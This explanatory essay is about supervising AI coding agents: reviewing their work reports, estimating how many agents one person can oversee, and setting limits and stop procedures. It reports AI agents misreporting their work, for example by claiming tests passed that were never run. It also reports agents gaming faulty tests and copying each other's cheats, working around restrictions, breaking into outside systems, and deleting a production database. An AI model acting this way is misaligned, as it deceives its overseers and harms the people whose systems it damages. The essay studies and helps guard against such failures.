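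Some reports were plainly unsupported. One agent reported that all tests passed when it had only searched the text of the test files without running them. Another reported pushing its changes to the shared copy of the code, but the log contained no such command. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich couldn't say how common unsupported reports were, because the language model they used to judge the claims often disagreed with a human. Of 99 claims also checked by hand, the model accepted 67% and the human 36%.

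In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of 435 reports from the same collection of sessions. One researcher compared the reports with the records, and another verified the results. The sessions come from developers who had agreed to publish their logs, so the rate may be different inside a company.

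Yang and colleagues also examined 339 claims that a user had challenged and the agent had then admitted were wrong or unsupported. About 69% overstated what the work had achieved, though the agent had often done something real. In one case it merged some changes, passed 225 tests and reported "Done", but it had pushed the result to the wrong place, so the changes never reached the request they were meant for. In another, it reported that a fix was live and healthy, but the health check had examined the previous version. Passing tests couldn't have revealed either problem, because the tests didn't check whether the changes had been delivered.

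*AgentSWE* (2026) tests whether coding agents can build other agents. The records contradicted nine of the agents' final reports, all of which claimed completion, but none of the 21 reports that admitted failure or partial completion. The sample is small, but it suggests that reviewers can usually trust an admission of failure and should focus their scepticism on claims such as "done", "fixed" and "verified".

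A second AI system can do part of this checking. Yang and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra instructions based on the kinds of error they had found, and had it compare each claim with the trace. It caught 87% of the unfaithful claims, and 91% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. When they only asked whether it could find any unfaithful claims, it caught 60%. As with the human reviewers, a specific question worked better than a general one. The researchers warn that their labels may share some of the detector's errors, so its true performance could be lower. They recommend that a person verify what it flags.

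An agent's written reasoning is becoming a less complete guide to what the agent did and why. Tool calls and their results are better evidence, because the surrounding software records them as they happen.

### Finding the decisive error in a trace

If the work is wrong, the supervisor may want to know where the agent made the mistake. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, define a decisive error as a mistake that, if corrected, would have turned the failure into a success, assuming the agent did everything correctly from then on. If a trace has several decisive errors, they choose the earliest. To find it, the reviewer has to imagine how the run would have gone with a mistake corrected, rather than simply look for the first thing that went wrong.

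Three specialists in AI agents applied this definition to 184 failed runs. They spent a combined 84 hours, or about 27 minutes per run, including checking one another's work. Each was unsure of 15% to 30% of their own labels. Many of the runs were short by current standards.

Long coding traces are harder to review. For *TRAJDEBUG*, a paper on automated diagnosis, Qi, Yin and colleagues (2026) had three trained reviewers look for the decisive step in each of 110 failed coding runs. The reviewers had details of the failing tests and suggestions from three AI models, but in 24 of the runs, no two reviewers chose the same step. The researchers dropped those runs. The remaining 86 averaged about 120 steps each, and the paper's automated method, which didn't have the test details, found the exact step in only 24% of them.

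One reason is that a failed trace contains many mistakes. In a separate sample of 50 failed runs, Qi and colleagues counted an average of 7.6 errors per run. The agent later corrected 62% of the errors that were not decisive, and another 7% did no harm because nothing depended on them. A reviewer who stops at the first error will often blame one that the agent later corrected.

Another reason is that the cause of a problem can come long before the problem becomes visible. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which an agent had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner where some files were. The agent renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and then reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. Someone who read only the end of this trace would think the colleague had simply not replied.

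Wang and colleagues studied 95 failed runs and estimate that the failure typically began 18% of the way through. In 72% of the runs, evidence of the error appeared in the trace before the failure became visible, but the agents seldom acted on it. These percentages are tentative because an AI model made the judgements and no one checked whether humans agreed with them. Supervisors may therefore find it useful to read a failed trace from the beginning and look for results that contradict what the agent went on to assume.

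*Failure as a Process* (2026) reports more hopeful results. Two people independently checked AI-drafted labels for each failed coding run, and they agreed closely (a kappa of 0.78 to 0.94). A good draft evidently makes the work manageable. But both people started from the same draft, which could have led them to the same mistake.

All these specialists knew that the run had failed. An ordinary reviewer first has to find out whether it failed, and can do so without locating the decisive error. They can reject the gym billing function because a refunded member still owes $40, without knowing which line caused the error. It makes sense to test the result first and read the whole trace only when something in the result needs explaining.

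### A procedure for reviewing

These studies point towards a four-step review, which the repair to the double-charging program can illustrate.

Before reading the agent's report, the reviewer goes back to the brief and restates its requirements as results. The brief for this repair requires that no customer pays twice and that a payment that failed can still go through. Starting with the brief should make the reviewer less likely to adopt the agent's description of the task in place of the original.

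Next, the reviewer lists what the agent assumed. The brief already names one assumption, that the payment provider recognises a repeated reference number, but the repair may also depend on the provider keeping that number long enough to cover a late retry. The agent can draft the list, but it may leave out assumptions it didn't recognise as assumptions. It also helps to ask what the agent looked for and couldn't find. Participants in the Microsoft studies wanted to know this, and asking would have revealed that the aquarium price was missing.

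The third step is to choose, for each important requirement, one piece of evidence that would expose an error, and to write down the expected result before looking. For the first requirement, the reviewer could have a test version of the provider accept a payment but withhold its reply, let the program retry, and check that there is exactly one charge. A repair that switched off retries would pass this test, so the second requirement needs its own test, in which the provider never receives the first payment and the retry has to collect it.

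Finally, the reviewer checks the result against a source other than the agent's account. Here that means opening the provider's record for the dummy customer instead of trusting the program's log or the report. The reviewer should also confirm that they tested the version about to go live. In one *AgentSWE* run, the agent vouched for a final file that differed from every version it had run.

Nobody has tested this procedure as a whole. The support for its parts is uneven:

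| Step | Evidence for it | What remains inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Restate the requirements | People judged wrong answers best with a list of requirements in one small study, but caught no more errors in a better-controlled one | That writing the list oneself works better than receiving it |
| List the assumptions | Reviewers missed consequential assumptions in a long trace, and some used a list to find errors | That the list raises the catch rate by itself |
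| Seek the revealing evidence | Programmers fixed 26 of 35 defects when they had such evidence and 2 of 36 when they didn't | That instructing people to seek it would have the same effect, and that predicting the result helps |
| Check outside the agent's account | Real reports often overstated success, and ticks based on the agent's trace may have raised false confidence | How many more errors reviewers would catch |

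The third step has the strongest support, so a reviewer with only ten minutes should probably spend most of them on it. How closely to check the work also depends on how much harm an error would do and how much other work is waiting. The step requires knowledge of the subject, as the difference between beginners and advanced programmers suggests. A reviewer who can't say what evidence would show the work to be wrong should pass it to someone who can, even if the report looks tidy.

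## Dividing attention among many agents

Reviewing an agent's work properly takes time, and a supervisor running several agents may have several reviews waiting. Robotics researchers faced the same problem when they asked how many robots one person could control. They call that number fan-out. For AI agents, it means the number of agents one person can keep doing useful work at the same time.

### Estimating fan-out

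Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich's estimate depends on a robot's neglect time and interaction time. Neglect time is how long the robot can work usefully without attention. Interaction time is how long a person must then spend on it before it can go back to work.

fan-out ≈ (neglect time ÷ interaction time) + 1

Suppose an agent runs alone for 20 minutes and then needs 5 minutes of attention. While it runs, the supervisor has time to deal with four others, so the fan-out is five. If each review takes 15 minutes, the fan-out falls to 2.3, so the supervisor can manage only two agents.

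In robot experiments, the number of robots one person could handle at once has been fairly small. In a search-and-rescue task described in *Plan or not* (2014), this number, called fan-out, was 2.30 for a robot that could plan and 1.66 for one that couldn't, so a robot took up about 43% of a person's time if it could plan and 60% if it couldn't. *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014) describes studies by Olsen and Wood in which people assigned goals to simulated robots searching an area. The benefit of extra robots levelled off at about eight, though Olsen and Wood expected that number to depend heavily on the task.

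Neglect time is harder to measure for an AI agent than it looks, because the agent can keep working after it has made a mistake. If it makes a false assumption after 3 minutes and works for another 17, its neglect time is 3 minutes, not 20. Many runs are also short. In Anthropic's study of agent autonomy, Claude Code typically worked for about 45 seconds at a stretch. If each stretch needs a minute of attention, the fan-out is less than two.

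### Queues and switching

The formula assumes the agents take turns. With a fan-out of five, each agent finishes just as the supervisor becomes free, and the supervisor never gets a break. Real agents finish at irregular times, so some will wait while the supervisor is busy with another.

The figures below come from a standard queueing model. It assumes that agent runs average 20 minutes and reviews average 5, that both vary randomly, and that the supervisor takes requests in the order they arrive.

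| Agents | Share of time the supervisor is busy | Average wait before a review starts | Runs reviewed per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 38% | 1 minute | 4.6 |
| 3 | 55% | 2 minutes | 6.6 |
| 5 | 80% | 6 minutes | 9.6 |
| 8 | 97% | 16 minutes | 11.6 |

Going from five agents to eight adds only two reviewed runs an hour and leaves the supervisor almost no time to think about anything else. A finished prototype can wait 16 minutes without harm, but the delay matters more when an agent needs a decision on whether to stop a payment run that has already begun. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, an Australian report by Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), lists oversight that saturates faster than people can intervene among the ways such systems fail.

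Switching between agents takes time too. A supervisor who turns from a billing repair to a marketing report has to recall the second agent's task and assumptions. If that takes two minutes, a 5-minute review becomes a 7-minute one, and the fan-out drops from five to just under four.

People can still save a lot of their own time by handling several machines at once. In *Non-Prehensile Manipulation in Clutter with Human-In-The-Loop* (2019), one person guided either one robot or four at once as they pushed through cluttered scenes. With a five-minute limit per scene, 20 scenes could take up to 100 minutes of the operator's time one by one, but only 25 minutes in groups of four. But when four ran at once, the robots took slightly longer to plan and succeeded less often, and the system spent an average of 15 seconds waiting for the operator.

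### Why longer runs may not help

Agents can now work alone for much longer, but this may raise fan-out only slightly because longer runs usually leave more to review. Suppose each review takes one minute, plus another minute for every five minutes of the run. A 20-minute run then needs a 5-minute review, which gives a fan-out of five. A four-hour run needs a 49-minute review, which gives a fan-out of 5.9. Under this assumption, fan-out stays below six however long the agent works.

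Review time could even grow faster than the length of the run, because later steps depend on earlier ones and the reviewer has to keep more of them in mind. If the four-hour run took two hours to review, the fan-out would be three. Fan-out would rise substantially only if the supervisor could check a long run almost as quickly as a short one.

One person can supervise dozens of agents without reading all their work when a computer can check the result. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) presents a proof of the theorem in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) reports that one researcher and dozens of agents wrote the proof in 11 days. It has 13 million lines, and reading one line a second without a break would take about 150 days. The researcher didn't have to read them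 to know that the steps were valid. Someone still had to check that the formal statement matched Fermat's theorem, but that is a far smaller job.

Early attempts failed because the agents lost track of the state of the project. Anthropic solved this by moving the work to Prove2Me, a platform that links each statement to the smaller ones it depends on, so that agents can find pieces that are ready to work on.

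In November 2026, Anthropic reported that 1,000 agents had reproduced the proof in 28.7 hours with no researcher steering them. They had an easier start because they began with 47 proved lemmas (intermediate results) from the first attempt and a list of 60 statements to prove. A classifier checked every command and file edit before it ran, and a separate monitor reviewed the agents' actions. Because software did nearly all of the checking, the experiment provides little evidence about how many agents a person can supervise. No comparable program can confirm that a billing repair treats customers properly.

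### Attention at Anthropic

Anthropic's study *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August 2026 the company's interactive agents were working six hours for every hour an employee worked.

The ratio doesn't mean that each employee was supervising six agents. *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), a Korean summary of the study, explains that the count includes only sessions that employees started themselves, but adds up the hours of any subagents, which are agents that a session launches to do part of its work. One session with five subagents could account for most of the ratio. The study also assumed that employees worked 40 hours a week, so if they worked longer, the true ratio was lower. The study's ratio for the research departments was 19 to 1.

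Agents in interactive sessions also spent about 80% of their time waiting for a person, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez's Fortune article *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (2026). Wilmers and colleagues conclude that human attention has become the bottleneck for what agents can produce.

The study also estimated how long employees would need to read everything their agents wrote, assuming 250 words a minute. The software engineer Lorin Hochstein gives the figures by department in a blog post, *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (2026):

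| Department | Hours needed to read one week's output | Share of a 40-hour week |
|---|---|---|
| Marketing and communications | 12 | 30% |
| Legal, policy and trust | 26 | 65% |
| Finance and accounting | 43 | 108% |
| Engineering and research | 424 | 1,060% |

Supervisors don't need to read everything an agent writes on the way to a result, so these figures overstate their work. Still, an engineer who read for 20 hours a week would get through less than 5% of the output. Engineers therefore have to leave most of it unread, and it matters whether they choose what to read or just read whatever is in front of them.

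Employees responded by spending more effort on managing agents, which the study calls meta-work and which rose from 10% to 22% of interactive sessions. This included writing instructions for groups of agents, building dashboards, having one agent review another's work, and setting up an agent to sort requests from the others. The percentages are shares of sessions, not of employees' working time, and come from an AI classifier that read one-line summaries of 2,000 chats.

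Hiring changed as well. Junior staff fell from 27% to 9% of new technical hires, and hiring managers gave more weight to autonomy and judgement relative to technical expertise and implementation. That shift makes sense for supervisors who must decide which of many agents to check. But in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, better programmers caught more silent defects, so an employer that gives expertise less weight could hire supervisors who choose the right work to check but miss what is wrong with it. The hiring study shows what interviewers looked for, but doesn't test whether the people they chose supervise agents better.

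Anthropic is only one company, and it is unusual because it sells the agents and its staff know them well. It also tripled in size within a year, which could have changed both hiring and working habits. It published only aggregate figures, so outsiders can't check the analysis.

The idle time may also matter less than it seems. Hochstein points out that the study never discusses whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. An idle agent costs little compared with an employee's time, and a supervisor who finishes a careful review while an agent waits may be making the right choice. Waiting becomes a problem when it delays something people need, and the 80% figure doesn't measure that.

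### More code than people can review

The best evidence of what happens to review comes from another company, a mid-sized software firm whose chief technology officer set a target in June 2025 of doubling each engineer's output with AI. Output was measured by the number of merged pull requests, which are proposed code changes that the firm accepts. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at the firm from January 2024 to April 2026.

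The average active developer's monthly pull requests rose from 21.2 to 44.3. Because the firm also had more developers, total pull requests roughly tripled, while the number of reviewers grew by only half. Each reviewer therefore had about twice as many to review.

| | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
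| Pull requests with an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The percentages understate the increase in unreviewed pull requests because the total also grew so much. For every 100 pull requests before the target, about 11 had no human review. By the end, there were 310 pull requests for every 100 before, and about 99 of the 310 had no human review, nine times as many as before.

The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. Reviewers may read a change carefully and still approve it without comment, so this doesn't prove that they were approving changes without checking them. It does suggest that they had limited time for detailed review, and that the extra pull requests didn't receive it.

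The pattern extends beyond one firm. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that about 80% of pull requests with no sign of AI use had a formal review by another person. The rate was typically about eight percentage points lower for pull requests with signs of AI use, and below 30% for accounts that submitted very large numbers of changes. Even in early 2024, before agents were in common use, only about half of the changes from such accounts had a human review, so AI can't explain the whole gap.

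### What reversion rates miss

He and colleagues found no sign that quality had collapsed. The share of pull requests that reverted, or undid, an earlier change fell slightly. Anthropic's study had a similar result when it compared agent-written code with code the same employees had written by hand in the same month and directory.

This is real evidence against a flood of obviously broken code, but a change is reverted only if someone notices a problem, traces it to that change and decides to undo it. For example, an agent's billing fix might still charge customers twice after a rare kind of timeout. The first complaint might arrive two months later, and the developer would probably write a new fix instead of reverting the old one. The reversion rate would then be the same as if the original fix had worked.

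He and his colleagues also looked for such repairs. Developers were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the 7 or 14 days after merging an AI-written change. But the researchers couldn't see whether a fix touched the same files, and they would have missed the complaint that came after two months. Neither measure captures code that works today but is hard to understand or change later.

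The number of problems can also grow even when the reversion rate does not rise. The researchers estimate that reversions per developer rose to 1.4 times their earlier level, while pull requests overall rose to 1.8 times theirs. A smaller share of pull requests was reverted, but the firm had more bad changes to deal with.

He and colleagues acknowledge this and conclude only that quality did not drop suddenly. The automated reviewers may have caught faults that people would have missed, in which case less human review did little harm. The firm had many new code repositories, where the gains were largest, and unlimited budgets for AI tools, so other companies may not see their output double. Even a smaller increase could leave them short of reviewers.

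### Mental strain

Controlling more machines may be harder on a supervisor even when there is time for all of them. Fan-out calculations don't account for this, since they treat the supervisor as equally capable all day. In *From One to Many* (2024), an experiment with groups of small robots, people reported a higher mental load when more of the robots they controlled were active. Their emotional arousal also rose with the number of active robots and the length of the session.

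Coding agents are only loosely comparable to moving robots because they mostly compete for attention through messages. One Anthropic employee described the experience as "an army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention". An engineer quoted by Hochstein compared agents to children who ask for help with a juice box as urgently as with a bleeding finger. If this is common, part of the strain comes from working out which requests matter, and supervisors could reduce it by deciding beforehand how to prioritize them.

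A tired supervisor may take longer over each review, which lowers the fan-out, or may keep up the pace by checking less. The second response, which resembles approval fatigue, is harder to notice because the number of finished tasks doesn't fall.

### Deciding what to check

A supervisor who can't check everything should start where a minute of checking prevents the most harm. Leaving out repair costs, the earlier cost model for review gives this as error rate × loss × catch rate ÷ minutes of review. Here are four finished tasks with invented figures:

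| Task | Chance of an error | Loss | Chance of catching it | Review time | Loss prevented per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email to 2,000 customers | 5% | $4,000 | 80% | 4 minutes | $40.00 |
| Billing repair | 10% | $5,000 | 50% | 20 minutes | $12.50 |
| Internal sales report | 30% | $200 | 50% | 10 minutes | $3.00 |
| Renamed variables | 2% | $100 | 50% | 5 minutes | $0.20 |

The sales report is the most likely to be wrong and the billing repair could do the most damage, but the email should come first because it takes so little time to check. With half an hour, the supervisor would check the email and the repair, then start on the report.

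Since nobody will calculate this for every task, and the inputs are guesses, a supervisor can instead sort work into a few levels by stakes and uncertainty before the agents start. The supervisor should rate uncertainty as high when the task is unfamiliar, the agent had to assume something important, or no good test exists. The agent's tone is a poor guide to uncertainty, as the juice box comparison suggests.

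The supervisor can then check a random sample of the low-stakes work. Suppose agents finish 200 routine tasks a week, 5% of them faulty, and the supervisor checks 20. If the supervisor catches 40% of the faults in the work they check, close to the rate in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, they will find no faults in about two weeks out of three. A week with no faults found is therefore weak evidence that the work is sound. Over ten weeks, they would find about four faults in 200 checks, or 2%. Dividing that by the 40% catch rate gives the true fault rate of 5%.

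Sampling on this scale stops only about one fault in 25, so it suits work where a missed fault does little harm. Its main use is to show whether a type of task still belongs in the low-stakes group. The sample has to be random, because if the supervisor picks only tasks that look odd, or lets the agent pick, the results won't represent the other tasks. A fault in the sample is also a reason to check similar tasks, since agents built on the same model may well repeat it, and errors can spread from one agent to another.

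Supervisors can protect time for careful checks by grouping interruptions. They might answer routine questions at set times, such as hourly, and tell agents to continue meanwhile with any work that doesn't depend on the answers. Only a short list of events, such as a possible payment error, should interrupt them immediately. Handling related tasks together also helps. *Traversing Supervisor Problem* (2022) models a person travelling between weeding robots that get stuck on a farm, where going to the most valuable robot each time isn't necessarily the best route. Similarly, a supervisor of AI agents can review two changes to the payment code in a row, so that they have to recall how it works only once.

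### Running fewer agents

When checks begin to slip, the supervisor should run fewer agents. Suppose each run takes 20 minutes and a proper review takes 10, which gives a fan-out of three. A supervisor who insists on running five can keep them busy by cutting each review to 5 minutes. If one task in ten has an error that costs $500, and the shorter review catches 20% of errors instead of 60%, the results would be as follows, leaving out queues and the cost of repairs:

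| | Tasks finished per hour | Cost of missed errors per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Three agents, 10-minute reviews | 6 | $120 |
| Five agents, 5-minute reviews | 12 | $480 |

The six extra tasks cost $360 in missed errors, or $60 each. That may be worthwhile for some work and not for other work, but a manager who counts only finished tasks will see that output has doubled, not the cost of the missed errors. The firm that He and colleagues studied had this problem because its chosen measure counted the extra pull requests but not the decline in human review. The researchers recommend setting targets for how much work people review, and how thoroughly, alongside any output target. They also advise deciding in advance which changes can go ahead without human review.

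A supervisor can look for similar signs in their own work, such as reviews getting shorter although the tasks haven't become easier, most approvals being given without comment, or being unable to say what one of the agents is doing without looking it up. A simple safeguard is to limit how many finished tasks can wait for review, and to start no new agent until the number falls below the limit. Some agents will then sit idle, but that is usually less wasteful than letting them produce more work that nobody will check.

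## Failures that arise because agents are fast and do not tire

Limiting the queue of finished work doesn't limit what an agent does while it is running. An agent that acts every three seconds takes 1,200 actions between hourly checks, so a fault continues for an average of 600 actions before the supervisor looks. For a person who takes one action a minute, the average is 30.

Suppose a billing agent starts mistakenly refunding $40 every three seconds. With hourly checks, the firm loses $24,000 on average before anyone notices, and $48,000 at worst. If the payment system instead blocks further refunds after 25 until a person approves them, the firm can lose no more than $1,000, however long the supervisor is away.

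### Damage done before anyone looks

An agent can cause a serious failure with a single action. In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms to manage bookings and payments. Its founder, Jer Crane, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that the agent was doing a routine task in a test environment when it ran into a problem with its credentials. It tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume, using an access token it had found in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to manage web addresses and didn't know that it also allowed deletions. The deletion took nine seconds and also removed the backups, which the hosting company, Railway, kept in the same volume.

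No supervisor could have stepped in within nine seconds, so closer watching would not have saved the database. A developer with the same problem would probably have asked a colleague for the right credentials, and somebody else would then have known about it. Railway's API didn't require confirmation before the deletion. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* reports that Crane blamed these surrounding systems more than the agent's decision. That seems right for prevention, since a token with narrower permissions would have blocked the deletion whatever the agent decided. PocketOS's written rule against unrequested destructive commands didn't prevent the deletion, though the rule was worded for version control.

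Ordinary software caused a much larger loss in 2012 at Knight Capital, an American stockbroker. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) describes how a technician failed to copy new code to one of eight servers. When the market opened on 1 August, old code on that server kept sending orders that had already been filled. In about 45 minutes, it turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades. Knight lost over $460 million, or about $10 million a minute.

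Knight's staff had several chances to notice the error. Before the market opened, an internal system sent them 97 emails mentioning it, but Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts and staff generally didn't read them. Senior staff saw an unusual position building up at the open. The account had a $2 million limit, but the limit wasn't connected to the flow of orders and the monitoring screen didn't display it. Knight also had no procedure for halting the system, which stayed connected to the market while technicians looked for the cause. At the rate Knight was losing money, five minutes of diagnosis cost about $50 million. Someone filling the orders by hand would have seen that each was complete, and could have made only a few hundred trades in that time.

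### Persistence where a person would stop and ask

People who can't finish a task usually stop at some point, if only because they get tired or the workday ends. An agent can keep trying to get past each obstacle until its budget runs out. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company's earlier models stopped and returned to the user when they reached the limits of their test environment, but a newer internal model often kept trying. In one case, the newer model had conflicting instructions about where to post a result. The user had told it to post only to an internal chat, but it spent an hour finding a way around its restrictions and published the result.

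In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models entered real companies' systems during cybersecurity tests. Each model was told to break into a fictional target and that it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. Each run involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work.

In one run, the agent accidentally made its target unreachable, recognised that the task was impossible, and tried to abort, but the command failed because Anthropic had set up the test software incorrectly. The agent tried to abort seven more times. Between attempts it kept working on the task, and it got into an outside party's system before its budget ran out. A person in that position could have phoned the organisers or left.

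In another run, the target shut down automatically after 24 hours, and the agent searched for it among other companies' systems. Anthropic later replayed this run with a working way to quit and a promise that quitting would carry no penalty. Starting from the point where it discovered its target was gone, the agent always quit within four steps. Starting from a later point, when it had begun debating whether its surroundings were real, it quit within ten steps only 40% of the time. ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident* reports that OpenAI reached a similar view, that agents should be allowed to give up, after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026.

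Reminding an agent of its limits also works better when the reminder is recent. Anthropic replayed parts of a third run and inserted a message that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The agent stopped 90% of the time when the message was the last thing it had read, 55% when it had taken one turn since, and 40% after three turns. Without the message, it never stopped. Anthropic suspects that the agent's own recent activity gives it momentum. If so, a limit stated in the brief may have little effect after the agent has taken several hundred actions.

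These percentages come from runs that had already gone badly wrong, replayed with a model simulating the results of the agent's actions. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use. In a simulated version of one test, its newer models took a severely harmful action about 30% of the time, compared with about 80% for the worst model. The billing agent probably won't behave this way often, but it could meet the same conditions, such as a test account that stops working halfway through a repair.

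A supervisor who suspects that an agent has gone too far can ask it, preferably with a specific question. In 75% of replays, one Claude model answered that it was authorised to access a company's system. When Anthropic then asked who had given that permission and whether it covered a real company's live system, the model conceded every time that it had no such permission. Another, less forthcoming model admitted possible harm in 13% of its answers, and in 27% when told that nobody running the test would read them. When Anthropic pressed it on why it was continuing despite possible harm, it stopped or scaled back only 7% of the time. Asking is therefore worthwhile, but the supervisor should pause the agent first and not treat a reassuring answer as evidence.

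### Late discovery

Early on 19 June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent that was researching medical spending broke into an Australian government portal for Medicare statistics and retrieved both public and non-public files. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from documents tabled in parliament:

| Date | What happened | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
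| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident internally | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm the weakness that the agent had found | 88 |
| 19 September | The Prime Minister's office and national cybersecurity officials learn of it | 92 |

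The first delay is partly due to the amount of work agents do. OpenAI found the incident by reviewing billions of past runs. Anthropic had a similar problem. Its first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed an incident from January, which the company found only in August. It then searched roughly 481 million transcripts, and an automated filter picked out 9.2 million for another AI model to check. A person spending one minute on each of these would need about 77 working years.

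People caused much of the remaining delay, and the same could have happened after a break-in by a person. OpenAI took about four weeks to report an incident it had already recorded, and emailed the report to an address for public tips that the agency checked once a day. The government wasn't confident it knew what the agent had done until OpenAI gave officials a technical briefing on 22 September, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026).

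Xinhua's *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (2026) reports that Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles described the impact of the breach as relatively minor, because the files held aggregated statistics and no individual's medical data. But nobody at OpenAI or in the government knew that in June. An employee who was refused the data would normally have asked for access or told a manager, so someone would have known about the problem that day. The agent's supervisor should therefore arrange to be told of refusals at once, since an agent that has just been denied something it needs may look for another way to get it.

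Warnings can also reach people who don't act on them. *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) describes one such case, similar to Knight's 97 emails. An alert is useful only if it goes to a named person who knows how to respond.

### Errors that agents share or copy

Agents built on the same model can make the same mistake without communicating. One of Anthropic's four incidents consisted of four separate runs in which the agent mistook the same real company for its fictional target. If five people each had an independent 10% chance of making a mistake, all five would make it once in 100,000 cases. Five copies of a model with the same error rate would all make it once in ten cases if they always erred together. Agreement among similar agents is therefore much weaker evidence than agreement among people who worked independently.

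Agents can also copy bad behavior from one another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, with designs and predictions fixed in advance. Each agent received a programming problem in which one of the tests expected a wrong answer. Agents could act honestly by submitting correct code that failed this test or reporting that the test was faulty, or they could cheat by writing code to pass it, which the instructions forbade.

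7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. In teams that shared a record of everyone's submissions, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted.

Copying doesn't explain the whole difference. The teams' instructions also said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, and that sentence was enough to make 30 of 68 lone agents cheat. A later experiment gives a fairer comparison because it varied the number of accepted cheats in the record. Increasing that number from zero to one raised the share of agents that cheated from 44% to 96% for the model used in most of the experiments, and from 9% to 86% for GPT-4.1. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. How far cheating spreads depends heavily on the model, and a supervisor can't assume that theirs will resist it.

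In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that then saw a cheat in the record cheated too. Vaid suggests that an accepted cheat serves partly as permission to cheat and partly as a method for doing it. Rejection withdraws the permission, but the agents can still read the method in the code.

The timing of the warning mattered more. When an honest agent posted a warning in the team chat about a cheat that had no label yet, 20% of agents cheated, but 82% did after the same warning if the record had already marked the cheat as accepted. Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbours, and planted one cheater in each. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. After three more rounds, 30% of agents were cheating where the honest agents stayed silent and 12% where they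 posted warnings.

The experiments all used programming problems with a single faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them. They show how readily cheating spreads once it starts, but not how often it starts in real work.

People also copy each other's shortcuts, and Vaid based the predictions on research showing that people break rules more readily after seeing others do so. But an employee usually has to hear about a shortcut, decide whether to trust a colleague, and risk being caught. This takes time, and a manager may find out in the meantime. Agents that read a shared record before each task can all come across a shortcut in the same round.

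### How much of this is new

Human organisations have all of these problems. People persist with failing projects, report incidents late and imitate colleagues who cut corners. Knight's loss shows that software without AI can do damage faster than its owners can react. A firm that handles such problems well is better prepared to oversee agents.

Agents seem to differ in more than speed, because they can change their approach. Knight's system could only send orders, so a limit on orders would have contained it. When the PocketOS agent met an obstacle, it used a credential nobody had intended for that purpose. This is another reason to prevent an outcome rather than block a single command.

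Because staff get tired, their colleagues also get unplanned chances to notice problems, such as when someone goes home, hands over a task or complains at lunch that it isn't working. An agent that works through the night provides no such chances unless the supervisor has arranged a pause.

It is unclear how common these failures are. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents acted clearly against the user's intention, but METR doesn't compare them with the number of runs in which nothing went wrong. The incident reports also don't compare agents with people given the same task and access. For example, a determined employee with the PocketOS token could have deleted the database just as quickly.

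### Limits and stop procedures

Before the agent starts, its supervisor should set limits on the harm it can do and have another system enforce them. The cap of 25 refunds works because the payment system applies it, whereas Knight's $2 million limit failed because it relied on a person to remember it, notice the breach and act.

The stopping conditions in the billing brief should also cover an unreachable test account, so that giving up counts as an acceptable result. Someone then has to check that the agent can stop in that case, for instance by disconnecting the test account on purpose. Anthropic's agent had an abort command, but it was broken, and a single trial might have revealed this.

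The supervisor needs a way to stop the agent that doesn't depend on the agent obeying. A message telling it to stop isn't enough, since even a fresh reminder failed one time in ten in Anthropic's replays. Crane recounts an earlier case in which a user told a coding agent not to run anything, and the agent acknowledged the instruction and then ran more commands. The stop procedure should end the session, including any subagents, and revoke the agent's credentials. It should also name the people who may use it and let them act before they know the cause of the problem.

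A drill will show whether this works. The supervisor could start the agent on dummy accounts, have a colleague order a stop without warning, and count the actions the agent takes afterwards. If stopping takes two minutes, an agent that acts every three seconds will take 40 more actions. The supervisor can use that count to decide how tight the automatic limits have to be.

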